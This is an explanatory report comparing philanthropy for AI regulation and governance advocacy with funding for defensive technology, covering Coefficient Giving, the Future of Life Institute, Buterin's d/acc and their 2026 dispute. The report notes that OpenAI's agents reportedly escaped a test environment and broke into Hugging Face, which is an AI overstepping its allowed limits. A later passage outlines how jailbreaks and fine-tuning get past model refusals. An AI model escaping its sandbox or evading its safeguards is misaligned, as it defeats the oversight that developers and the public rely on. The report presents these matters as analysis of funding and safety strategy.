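# Funding AI regulation and governance advocacy versus building defensive technology

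## The two groups of donors and how each expects its money to reduce risk

Private donors fund AI safety to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. They mostly worry that people might misuse a powerful AI system, for example to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid, or that developers might lose control of a system that acts on its own. Donors can fund advocacy for rules that restrain the companies building AI, or they can fund defences that stop attacks, whoever launches them.

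Much of the money for AI regulation comes from funders with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where a donation does the most good. They pay for governance advocacy, which covers policy research, placing experts in government, lobbying and public campaigns. Donors who prefer to fund defensive technology often draw on d/acc, or defensive acceleration, an outlook that Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Matt Clifford, co-founder of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, wrote in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) that a society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better protection.

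### Two theories of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a donor expects a grant to lead to the result wanted. It stands first among the selection criteria in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, a call that closed in January 2026. Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked applicants for a plausible strategy for making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and for activities that followed from that strategy. For governance advocacy the chain runs:

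grant → ideas and trained people → a rule → enforcement → changed conduct by developers

The donor's money directly affects only the first steps toward reducing risk. Coefficient invited work in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the internal policies of AI companies, international agreements, law, and the study of how a catastrophe might happen. Much of this is research that develops a loose idea, such as mandatory testing of new models, in enough detail for officials to debate and implement it. Coefficient also pays for fellowships, mentorship and courses that prepare people for jobs in government and industry. A new grantee typically gets $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

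Someone with authority then has to adopt the idea, and the donor can only try to persuade them. According to *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, few teams can turn technical ideas into enforceable standards or communicate with both major American parties. Without such teams, legislation may be late, weak, or written the way industry prefers.

To work, a rule also needs an agency that can see what developers are doing and employs people able to judge it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has noted that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain struggle to keep their staff, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Finally, developers have to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as running a test or holding back a model, though they might prefer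 to restructure a project so that the rule doesn't apply.

This long chain of steps attracts donors because, if every step works, one rule binds all the developers in a country at once, including those who would never have taken precautions on their own. Coefficient also supports a shorter route, in which companies adopt safety policies voluntarily. This avoids the need to pass a law, but it also means that no regulator enforces the policies.

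The chain for defensive technology has fewer links:

grant → a working tool → wide adoption → attacks that fail

Engineers can check the first step fairly directly, by testing whether a filter removes particles from the air or whether a program withstands a known attack. Adoption is harder to check. Buterin's follow-up to his first essay, *d/acc* (2025), illustrates adoption with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air heavily, people carry pocket testers that detect the new virus in breath or room air, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months without a government order.

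An epidemic grows while each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when the average is below one. In an invented example, each case would infect four people, filters cut this to two, and everyone who follows the protocol infects nobody. If 60% of people follow it, the average is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies away. If only 40% do, the average is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the outbreak grows, even though the tester works just as well. In computer security, by contrast, a hospital that fixes its own software gains some protection even if its neighbours do nothing.

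Getting millions of people to use a defensive tool also takes money, so Clifford's description of better defensive technology as "close to a free lunch" fits the finished tool better than the work of spreading it. Buterin acknowledged that many businesses make their money from a central point of control, such as a patent or a closed platform, which d/acc aims to remove. Open-source defences therefore often need donations long after the prototype works, and Buterin has spent years on mechanisms for allocating that kind of money.

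The last link holds only while the defences cover the routes that attackers actually take. Buterin named three ways an AI might seize power and paired each with a defence: cyber-defence against hacking the world's computers, biodefence against creating a "super-plague", and what he calls info-defence against persuading people to trust the AI or distrust each other. Info-defence consists of tools that help people judge what is true. The same protections would work against a human attacker, which is a large part of their appeal to a donor who cannot tell whether misuse or loss of control is the likelier danger.

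### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to TNW, it has directed about $7 billion since 2014. AI safety is one of roughly a dozen causes it funds. Its public grant lists suggest that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and an estimate from August 2026 puts the 2026 figure at $1 billion. Both figures are rough and cover all AI safety work, including technical research as well as policy.

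The 2026 estimate looks high. Berger said in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in the year. Coefficient confirmed in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) that half of that is going to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. AI safety could receive $1 billion only if all the other causes received almost nothing, or if the total has grown a good deal since September.

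Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors, but it also runs its own funds. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to design giving strategies for wealthy donors. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its total for the year before. An estimate of $350 million for 2026 is simply double what Longview appears to have moved in the first half of the year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller and more personal. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has financed it since 2019. It made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn is unusually open about his giving. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a public commitment for the years 2020 to 2024, and he published an overview for each of them.

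The best-known donor to defensive technology is Buterin. In 2021 he received a large accidental windfall from the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave part of it to Balvi, a fund for protection against Covid and other airborne diseases. Buterin reported that Balvi had backed vaccines, cheap rapid tests, air filters, research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, and a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Balvi requires its projects to be open source. He has also given to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose later direction he disagreed with. In 2026 he set aside money for open and verifiable hardware and software.

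The other d/acc programmes are small. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered grants that typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, plus office space in San Francisco or Berlin and time on private computing clusters. Foresight justifies the programme by the risk that AI brings "civilization-destroying capabilities" and by the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few hands. Part of the call is for computing equipment that individuals or communities physically own. Grantees must publish their code, data and results. The listing service fundsforNGOs puts the programme's budget at about $3 million a year. An earlier Foresight scheme, which included security technologies among its fields, aimed at about $5 million.

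Entrepreneur First invests instead of giving grants. In 2024 Clifford ran its def/acc programme for founders of defensive companies. Founders received a stipend for twelve weeks. The firm then gave those it chose to back $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Such an investor relies on customers to spread its companies' tools. Tools with buyers don't need continuing donations, but this approach leaves out protections such as clean air in public places, which benefit everybody and which few individuals will pay for.

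By these figures, Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 was more than a hundred times the yearly budget of Foresight's programme. This comparison overstates how much of the money goes to regulation and governance, because a good part of Coefficient's AI spending goes to research and engineering.

More money may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. TNW pointed out that a fall in AI shares would also shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies.

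### What d/acc means

Buterin wrote his first essay in November 2023, when technologists were divided over AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto for faster technological progress, and the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement wanted to speed up all technology, including AI. Others wanted to slow AI down or control it tightly. That same month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining its grounds, then reinstated him after employees threatened to leave.

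Buterin concluded from the episode that too many plans gave a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they would use it wisely. He wanted an approach that dealt with the risks without such a group, and called it d/acc. The "d" could stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruism that society should speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. Buterin described d/acc to effective altruists as a rebranding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

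His central claim is that people can govern themselves where defence is easy, but need a strong protector, and tend to end up under one, where attack is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loose federation of cantons survive among stronger neighbours. He argues that technology can offer similar protection, and he sorts the candidates into four fields. Physical defence includes local supplies of energy and food that keep people alive when trade breaks down, and biodefence covers disease. Cyber-defence covers digital threats where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Info-defence covers those where they may not agree, such as a disputed news story.

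Buterin admitted that the sorting is imprecise, since some technologies serve both attack and defence and their role can change over time. He offered some evidence that the public shares his distrust of central control. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would prefer advanced AI to be controlled by a single body with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, whether the single body was a company, a government or an international organisation. Although the results were strikingly consistent, the polls were small and the respondents self-selected, so they are weak evidence about public opinion.

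In January 2025 Buterin spelled out the full phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and explained it by considering the idea without each element in turn.

- Without "defensive", the result is decentralized acceleration of everything. This may prevent one particular faction from ruling the world, but if attack is easier than defence, catastrophe remains a constant danger, and somebody can always offer protection and make their rule permanent. Nor does it answer the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AI systems.
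- Without "decentralized", safety depends on a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin's examples come from Covid: research with government money that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates that provoked a lasting backlash.
- Without "acceleration", the programme becomes one of slowing technology down. Buterin objects that delay forfeits enormous benefits, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that it sometimes works, and cites the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

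The Covid examples give uneven support to the case for decentralization. The origin of the virus remains uncertain, as Buterin's wording allows, and a health authority's slowness or mistakes are as much a reason to improve it as to do without one. Buterin's followers also differ more on decentralization than on any other element. Clifford's version drops the word "decentralized", and one of his questions for founders was what tools governments will need against terrorists with stronger hacking abilities. A company that built such tools would be defensive, but might make the state more powerful.

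In 2023 Buterin acknowledged that the four fields were not a full answer to AI that far exceeds human ability. For that problem he proposed a separate path, in which people work ever more closely with AI tools and eventually connect their brains to computers. The critics he found most persuasive replied that such AI may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build defences without also slowing its development.

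### Where the camps overlap

The two groups roughly agree on the size of the danger. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave a similar number. Buterin added that he takes the risk of a totalitarian world government with access to AI as seriously as many others take extinction. Wiblin recalled that the first essay had won praise both from Andreessen and from campaigners who want AI stopped.

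Tallinn, whom Buterin thanked for comments on that essay, has priorities that don't fit neatly into either group. The restrictions he wants include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with veto power, and off-switches. He also supports constructive projects, including AI that assists human thinking, medical technology, work on positive moralities, safety specifications for AI systems, and hardware controls. Hardware controls combine the two approaches, since a chip that refuses to run without permission is a piece of engineering designed to enforce a rule.

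Coefficient also funds builders. Its largest recent technical grants include $36.6 million to Redwood Research for AI control, meaning methods for keeping a system safe even if it tries to act against its operators. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, though no law required it to. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Berger defended the arrangement to the news outlet Semafor, arguing that philanthropy can act sooner than government and that AI companies should not regulate themselves.

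Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, posted in September 2026, calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient listed prizes for finding security flaws among the work its governance call could fund. It also holds investments in AI and biosecurity and has promised equity from them to a charity that distributes bed nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

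Some backers of defensive technology also have ties to governance work. The Foresight Institute included AI insurance and "open governance" in its call for proposals, and its past grantees include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. With an applicant's consent, it may pass a proposal to Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme whose first backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz. Before he turned to defensive startups, Clifford advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

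Buterin accepts some rules. He wrote in 2025 that if dangerous AI might be only five years away, he would support liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, chiefly for those who use AI but also for those who deploy or develop it. He suggested extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to buy better security. If liability proved too weak, he would back a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He regarded both measures as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. He also wanted any cut in computing power to bind everyone equally, including armies, and opposed plans in which one country races ahead and then limits its rival.

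## Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute and the break of 2026

In 2021 Buterin gave a large part of his Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. He expected them to sell for $10 million to $25 million, but they sold for roughly $500 million. In March 2026 he publicly criticised the direction FLI had taken since the gift.

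Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, and Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. FLI is an AI safety organisation with its own donors, independent of Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave FLI $1.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $500,000. The latest grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* is $176,000 from 2020. FLI valued Buterin's gift at $665.8 million, about 350 times the total it had received from Coefficient.

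### From joke tokens to an endowment

The makers of Shiba Inu sent Buterin the tokens without asking him, so they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The price then soared. *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a post on the same forum, puts his holdings of such tokens at about $13 billion at their peak and credits effective altruists with encouraging him to sell and donate them. Such a figure multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, which assumes that all of them could be sold at that price.

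Buterin expected the price of his shiba inu tokens to collapse and hurried to sell them. In Malwa (2026), *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, he recalls that to unlock the funds he had to phone his stepmother in Canada and ask her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining tokens equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India that later passed part of its money to Balvi.

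Buterin's low estimate of what the tokens would fetch was reasonable at the time. CryptoRelief's share was worth over $1 billion on paper, but the head of the exchange Crypto.com told Fortune (2021) that the market was too thin to absorb so many tokens and the real sum was probably much lower. FLI had shown Buterin a plan that covered biological and nuclear dangers as well as AI, and work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. In June 2021, FLI announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing the largest risks. That was as much as Buterin had expected the whole gift to raise, and about a twentieth of what FLI turned out to have.

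Reports differ on whether FLI alone raised the $500 million. Malwa wrote that FLI raised about that much and that CryptoRelief managed "a similar exit", which gives the total of $1 billion. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026) gives $500 million as the two organisations' combined proceeds.

FLI's tax returns support Malwa's account. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces figures from the returns, FLI began 2021 with net assets of $2.4 million. During the year it recorded $670.5 million in contributions and a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from selling Buterin's tokens for less than they were worth when FLI received them, the tokens sold for about $542 million. FLI ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million, which would be impossible if it had received only part of a shared $500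 million.

Nearly all of this money left the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own books the following year. FLI's *2023 financial statement*, which also covers 2022, records $372.7 million in grants and $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. At the end of that year, $11.6 million remained.

Much of the money went to organisations that FLI had set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists the Lightcone Foundation as the largest recipient, with $162.6 million. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but Lightcone's 2022 tax return, as summarised by the data site Siviq, shows exactly the same amount. Lightcone's board consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. Another $25.0 million went to the Future of Life Foundation, which planned to start three to five organisations a year.

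That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants without a named recipient in these records. FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, gave Politico a partial explanation. He said that most of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). A donor-advised fund is an account at another charity, from which the giver recommends grants later. Cumming called the arrangement routine for nonprofits with large resources, but it makes the money harder for outsiders to follow.

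FLI now relies largely on money that Lightcone sends back. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a transfer of $21.05 million, which matches FLI's accounts for 2024, and Lightcone sent another $45.2 million in 2025. The two payments equal about 45% of what Lightcone held at the end of 2022, not counting any later investment gains. FLI raises little elsewhere. An earlier version of its *Finances* page reported only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024.

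### The turn to public campaigning

FLI did political work before it became rich, and it continued quietly for a while afterwards, on matters followed mostly by specialists. Its 2021 grants included $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), FLI said it had helped shape an American bill on preparing for global catastrophes and contributed to the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

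FLI began to address a much larger public on 22 March 2023, when it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. FLI urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The signatories included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, though Bordelon credits the letter with stirring debate in Washington and London.

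Lobbying produced a more tangible result. According to Bordelon, FLI's lobbyists helped ensure that the AI Act included rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products run on. FLI thus reached the third step in the chain of governance advocacy, an adopted rule, although many other groups and governments also shaped the Act. In the United States, FLI called for licences for AI development and spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023. Cumming said FLI's charitable status limited its lobbying to $1 million a year.

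On 22 October 2025 FLI released a much shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. No government has enacted such a ban.

The next campaign, "Protect What's Human", had an $8 million advertising budget and a declaration with more than 700 signatories. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) traces it to a closed meeting that FLI held in New Orleans for about 90 leaders from the left and the right, who didn't know who else would be there until they arrived.

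FLI's spending grew with its ambitions. The table combines FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 with its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
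| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The marketing and communications line comes closest to measuring advocacy. It grew sixfold in two years, but it leaves out the salaries of lobbyists and policy staff. FLI spent $17.6 million on all its own programmes in 2025, so its in-house advocacy probably cost between $5.8 million and $17.6 million. Some of its grants also support advocacy by others, while some pay for research.

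Malwa describes FLI as "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", which is closer to the size of the gift than to FLI's spending. FLI spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, more than half of it on grants. That total excludes money from other sources spent by its sister organisations, such as Future of Life Action and Research.

### Buterin's objections

Buterin set out his disagreement in a post on X on 13 March 2026, after raising it privately with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) several times. His gift was unconditional and five years old, so he had no money left to withdraw, although some news outlets ran headlines saying he had withdrawn his support. On its current *Finances* page, FLI calls him its "largest donor by far" and adds that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

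Buterin's broadest complaint was that FLI had made cultural and political action its main method. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him warning that coordinated political action backed by large pools of money easily has unintended outcomes, and can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intends it.

A backlash would be one such outcome, and there is some evidence for it. Bordelon's article presented the gift as a reason to worry about FLI, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told him she feared its influence on officials who do not understand the technology well. A large sum from one cryptocurrency fortune is easy for opponents to attack, whatever the merits of the policy. But the New Orleans meeting and the declaration brought together people who rarely agree, so the campaigning has also won FLI allies.

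Whether the proposals are authoritarian depends partly on who would have to obey them. The pause letter asked every laboratory to stop, and the superintelligence statement proposed a ban without naming any exempt company or country. Enforcing either would require state power, but so would the temporary cut in computing power that Buterin accepts as a last resort, provided it binds everyone equally. In his 2026 post, he worried that laws rarely do this because governments usually exempt their national security agencies, which he sees as often a source of the danger. The superintelligence statement is one sentence long and does not settle what exemptions a law would contain.

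His second, more technical objection concerned FLI's main approach to biological safety, which he described as putting guards into AI models and biosynthesis devices "so that they refuse to create bad stuff". A biosynthesis device assembles DNA to order. A guard in the device can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and refuse a match. In a language model, the guard is mostly training in which the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them.

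Buterin called this "very fragile" because there are many ways around it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by putting a dangerous question in a story. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can weaken the refusals. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A person who wants forbidden DNA might look for a machine without the check, or order harmless-looking fragments and join them later.

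Repeated attempts make the weakness worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard fails once in every 200 attempts and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it holds through 500 attempts is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8%, so an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance of getting through. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block a user after the first suspicious requests, but nobody can do that for a copy on the user's own machine. An air filter avoids this problem because it removes particles from the air regardless of who made a virus or how many times they tried, though it does nothing against a disease that spreads by touch or through water.

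This is a good argument against relying on guards alone, but a weaker one against having any. An attacker who needs both advice from a model and DNA from a machine has to get past two checks. If each check independently stopped 95% of attackers, only one in 400 would pass both. Many would-be attackers also lack the skill or patience to try hundreds of times. Buterin's wording is consistent with this, since he objected to "putting all your eggs" into the strategy.

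FLI as a whole has not done that. The grants in Kindora's profile include several million dollars for better news and truth-finding tools, $620,000 for research on the consequences of nuclear war, and more than $1 million for conserving biodiversity. His complaint about biology is harder to dismiss, because none of the listed grants has vaccines, clean air or disease detection as its stated purpose, and these are the defences Buterin has funded through Balvi. The list may be incomplete, since money in a donor-advised fund can go out under the name of the charity that holds it.

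Buterin then argued that relying on guards pushes people towards harsher controls. If safety depends on refusals and anyone can strip them from an open-weight model, people are tempted to ban open-source AI. Once only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, people are tempted to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate and prevent everyone else from catching up. He warned that such approaches easily backfire because they make the rest of the world an enemy.

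The first part of this prediction has some basis in FLI's record. Bordelon described limits on open-source models and government licences as regulations that FLI favours. Such limits might apply only to the most powerful models, which would fall short of a ban, but they follow the reasoning Buterin described. Mitchell thought that such rules could entrench the leading companies even if that was not their purpose. The superintelligence statement covers only systems far beyond human ability, so it would not restrict today's open models.

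There is little sign that FLI wants one company to win. FLI has not proposed this, and Buterin extrapolated it from restrictions on open models. Backing one company would contradict a ban that applies to all of them, and Cumming rejected the suggestion that FLI promotes rules to benefit companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. FLI also refuses donations from companies that are trying to build general AI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Its independence is imperfect, because Tallinn, one of its five directors, has invested in both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. FLI says he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

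### FLI's reply and what the two still share

According to Buterin, FLI justified the change by saying that general AI was approaching fast and that somebody had to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. Tallinn had made a similar case on a podcast in November 2023. He said he had spent about a decade supporting AI safety research but that it was "not going to be there in time", so he would concentrate on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists.

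Critics of Buterin's first essay had already raised the same objection about time against defensive technology. Short timelines favour whichever method can show results first. That is not necessarily advocacy, since laws are often slow too, as the pause letter's failure suggests.

The figures support the argument about budgets. Cumming told Bordelon in 2024 that FLI's "modest efforts" were tiny compared with the industry's campaign against regulation. In 2026 Leading the Future, a political group that wants light rules for AI, reported about $51 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is almost nine times what FLI spent on marketing and communications in 2025. The comparison is loose, because Leading the Future funds election campaigns, which FLI, as a charity, is not allowed to do.

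Aguirre, now FLI's executive director, replied to Buterin that FLI also funds secure chips, formal verification and work on coordination. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip does what its specification requires, which can rule out whole classes of security flaws. Secure chips and formal verification are close to what Buterin wants more of, so part of the dispute is about what share of FLI's funding goes to them. Outsiders cannot easily work out that share, because FLI's accounts for 2025 give a single total of $26.7 million for grants without naming the recipients, and Kindora's profile does not list chips or formal verification as a purpose of the earlier grants it covers.

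Buterin still supported some of FLI's recent work. Malwa reports that he was "heartened" by its pro-human AI declaration, which he praised for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as Americans, Europeans and Chinese. He also welcomed its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands. The declaration appears to be the one behind "Protect What's Human", the $8 million advertising campaign. If so, it came from the same turn to cultural and political action that he was criticising.

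## Grants for policy research and government expertise

While FLI took its case to the public, Coefficient Giving put much of its policy money into people who advise governments. It pays think tanks to study AI and pays to train specialists and place them in Congress and federal agencies. The recipients choose which policies to recommend, so Coefficient can affect many decisions without asking for a particular law. American tax law encourages this approach because Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, would owe a penalty tax on money earmarked for lobbying but can support research or an organisation's general budget.

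### What the grants paid for

These five grants come from the public databases of Coefficient and Good Ventures.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) |
| Technology Policy Fellowship, later Horizon | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Train 15 fellows and place them with host organisations |
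| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | General support |
| RAND Corporation | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Training, a graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, made the Georgetown grant largely because of its confidence in Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the grant to January 2019. People in defence, intelligence and policymaking had told the funder that Matheny was credible, and it considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, with effects that depended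 on details nobody could yet foresee, and thought good advisers would be useful whatever those decisions turned out to be.

In 2019, Coefficient thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and could feed an arms race. But it also worried that regulating AI too early might do harm, and it listed the chance that CSET would lead to such regulation as a risk of the grant.

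Coefficient also wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the Biden White House, but Coefficient gave CSET another $42 million in 2021. CSET reported that this took its total funding past $100 million and would sustain it through 2025.

Matheny later became head of RAND, a much older and larger think tank, and Coefficient began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift, of $5.5 million, partly because of his record in earlier jobs. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported another $10 million for biosecurity a month later. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million from October 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the $2.5 million in the table. Open Philanthropy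 also gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which brings the total to at least $34.5 million, not counting a gift in July 2024.

The fellowship puts people into policy jobs. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy lists for 2022, five went to government offices, including the Defense Department and the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The grant comes to about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme. The fellowship then moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile by a group that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes the institute's purpose as bridging the talent gap between technical experts and the government.

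That gap is still wide. As of October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to recruit what looked like the first (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…*).

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies standards, computing power and international rules, shows how Coefficient's support can grow. Open Philanthropy first gave it $2,916,898, then added $828,049 in April 2024. A 2025 grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, was about three times the two earlier grants combined. General support leaves the institute free to choose its projects, but it must seek more funding when the two-year grant ends. Renewal decisions give a funder considerable influence over a field, even if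 it never comments on a draft.

### The call for proposals and what replaced it

Most groups start smaller than CSET did. In its call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving preferred to keep a first grant below about $2 million a year and to increase it after seeing results. Its six areas included work such as:

- **Technical governance:** ways to monitor computing power, tests of what models can do, and better protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
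- **Policy development:** detailed proposals for governments.
- **Company policy:** outside audits, incident reports and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a certain precaution if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.
- **International governance:** workable agreements among the countries that matter most for AI.
- **Law:** research on liability and antitrust, and help with drafting.
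- **Strategic analysis:** forecasts of how quickly AI will advance, and studies of how a catastrophe could happen.

Applicants began with a short form that Coefficient expected to take no more than an hour. Staff looked mainly at the theory of change and the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. Someone who wanted to write a security standard for AI companies, for example, would have had to explain who might adopt it and how that would make the theft of a dangerous model less likely. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which was expected to take another two to six hours, and discussed it with a staff member.

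The terms allowed some dissent. Coefficient invited applications from across the political spectrum and would consider research arguing that a popular proposal was unworkable or unwise. But it excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophe, and advised applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably help. It also discouraged proposals to found new organisations with broad aims, which roughly describes CSET in 2019. With an applicant's permission, Coefficient could show a proposal to more than 20 other philanthropists, so its opinion might influence their grants as well as its own.

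Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026. It expected to spend more on AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to devote more time to finding and filling important gaps. This makes sense if the most valuable projects have no applicants, for example because nobody has thought of founding the necessary organisation. The drawback is that the funder loses ideas its staff would not have had, and the field depends more on their judgment. However, Project Tailwind, the call for founders that followed in September, gave outsiders another way to apply.

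### How far an idea can be followed

Licensing, which would require companies to get a government permit to build advanced AI, is an unusual case where an idea can be followed from a grant towards an official text. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. By September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a framework for AI legislation. Alstott testified to a Senate panel about catastrophic risks that month, and around the same time Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee.

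Politico documented each of these events, but the links between them are weak. Coefficient gave the money for training and a research fund, and there is no evidence that it paid for Alstott's proposal. The proposal followed the money so closely that he may well have started writing it before the money arrived. He told the people he sent it to that it was not a RAND report, and RAND's spokesman said that Coefficient's gifts did not influence RAND's recommendations.

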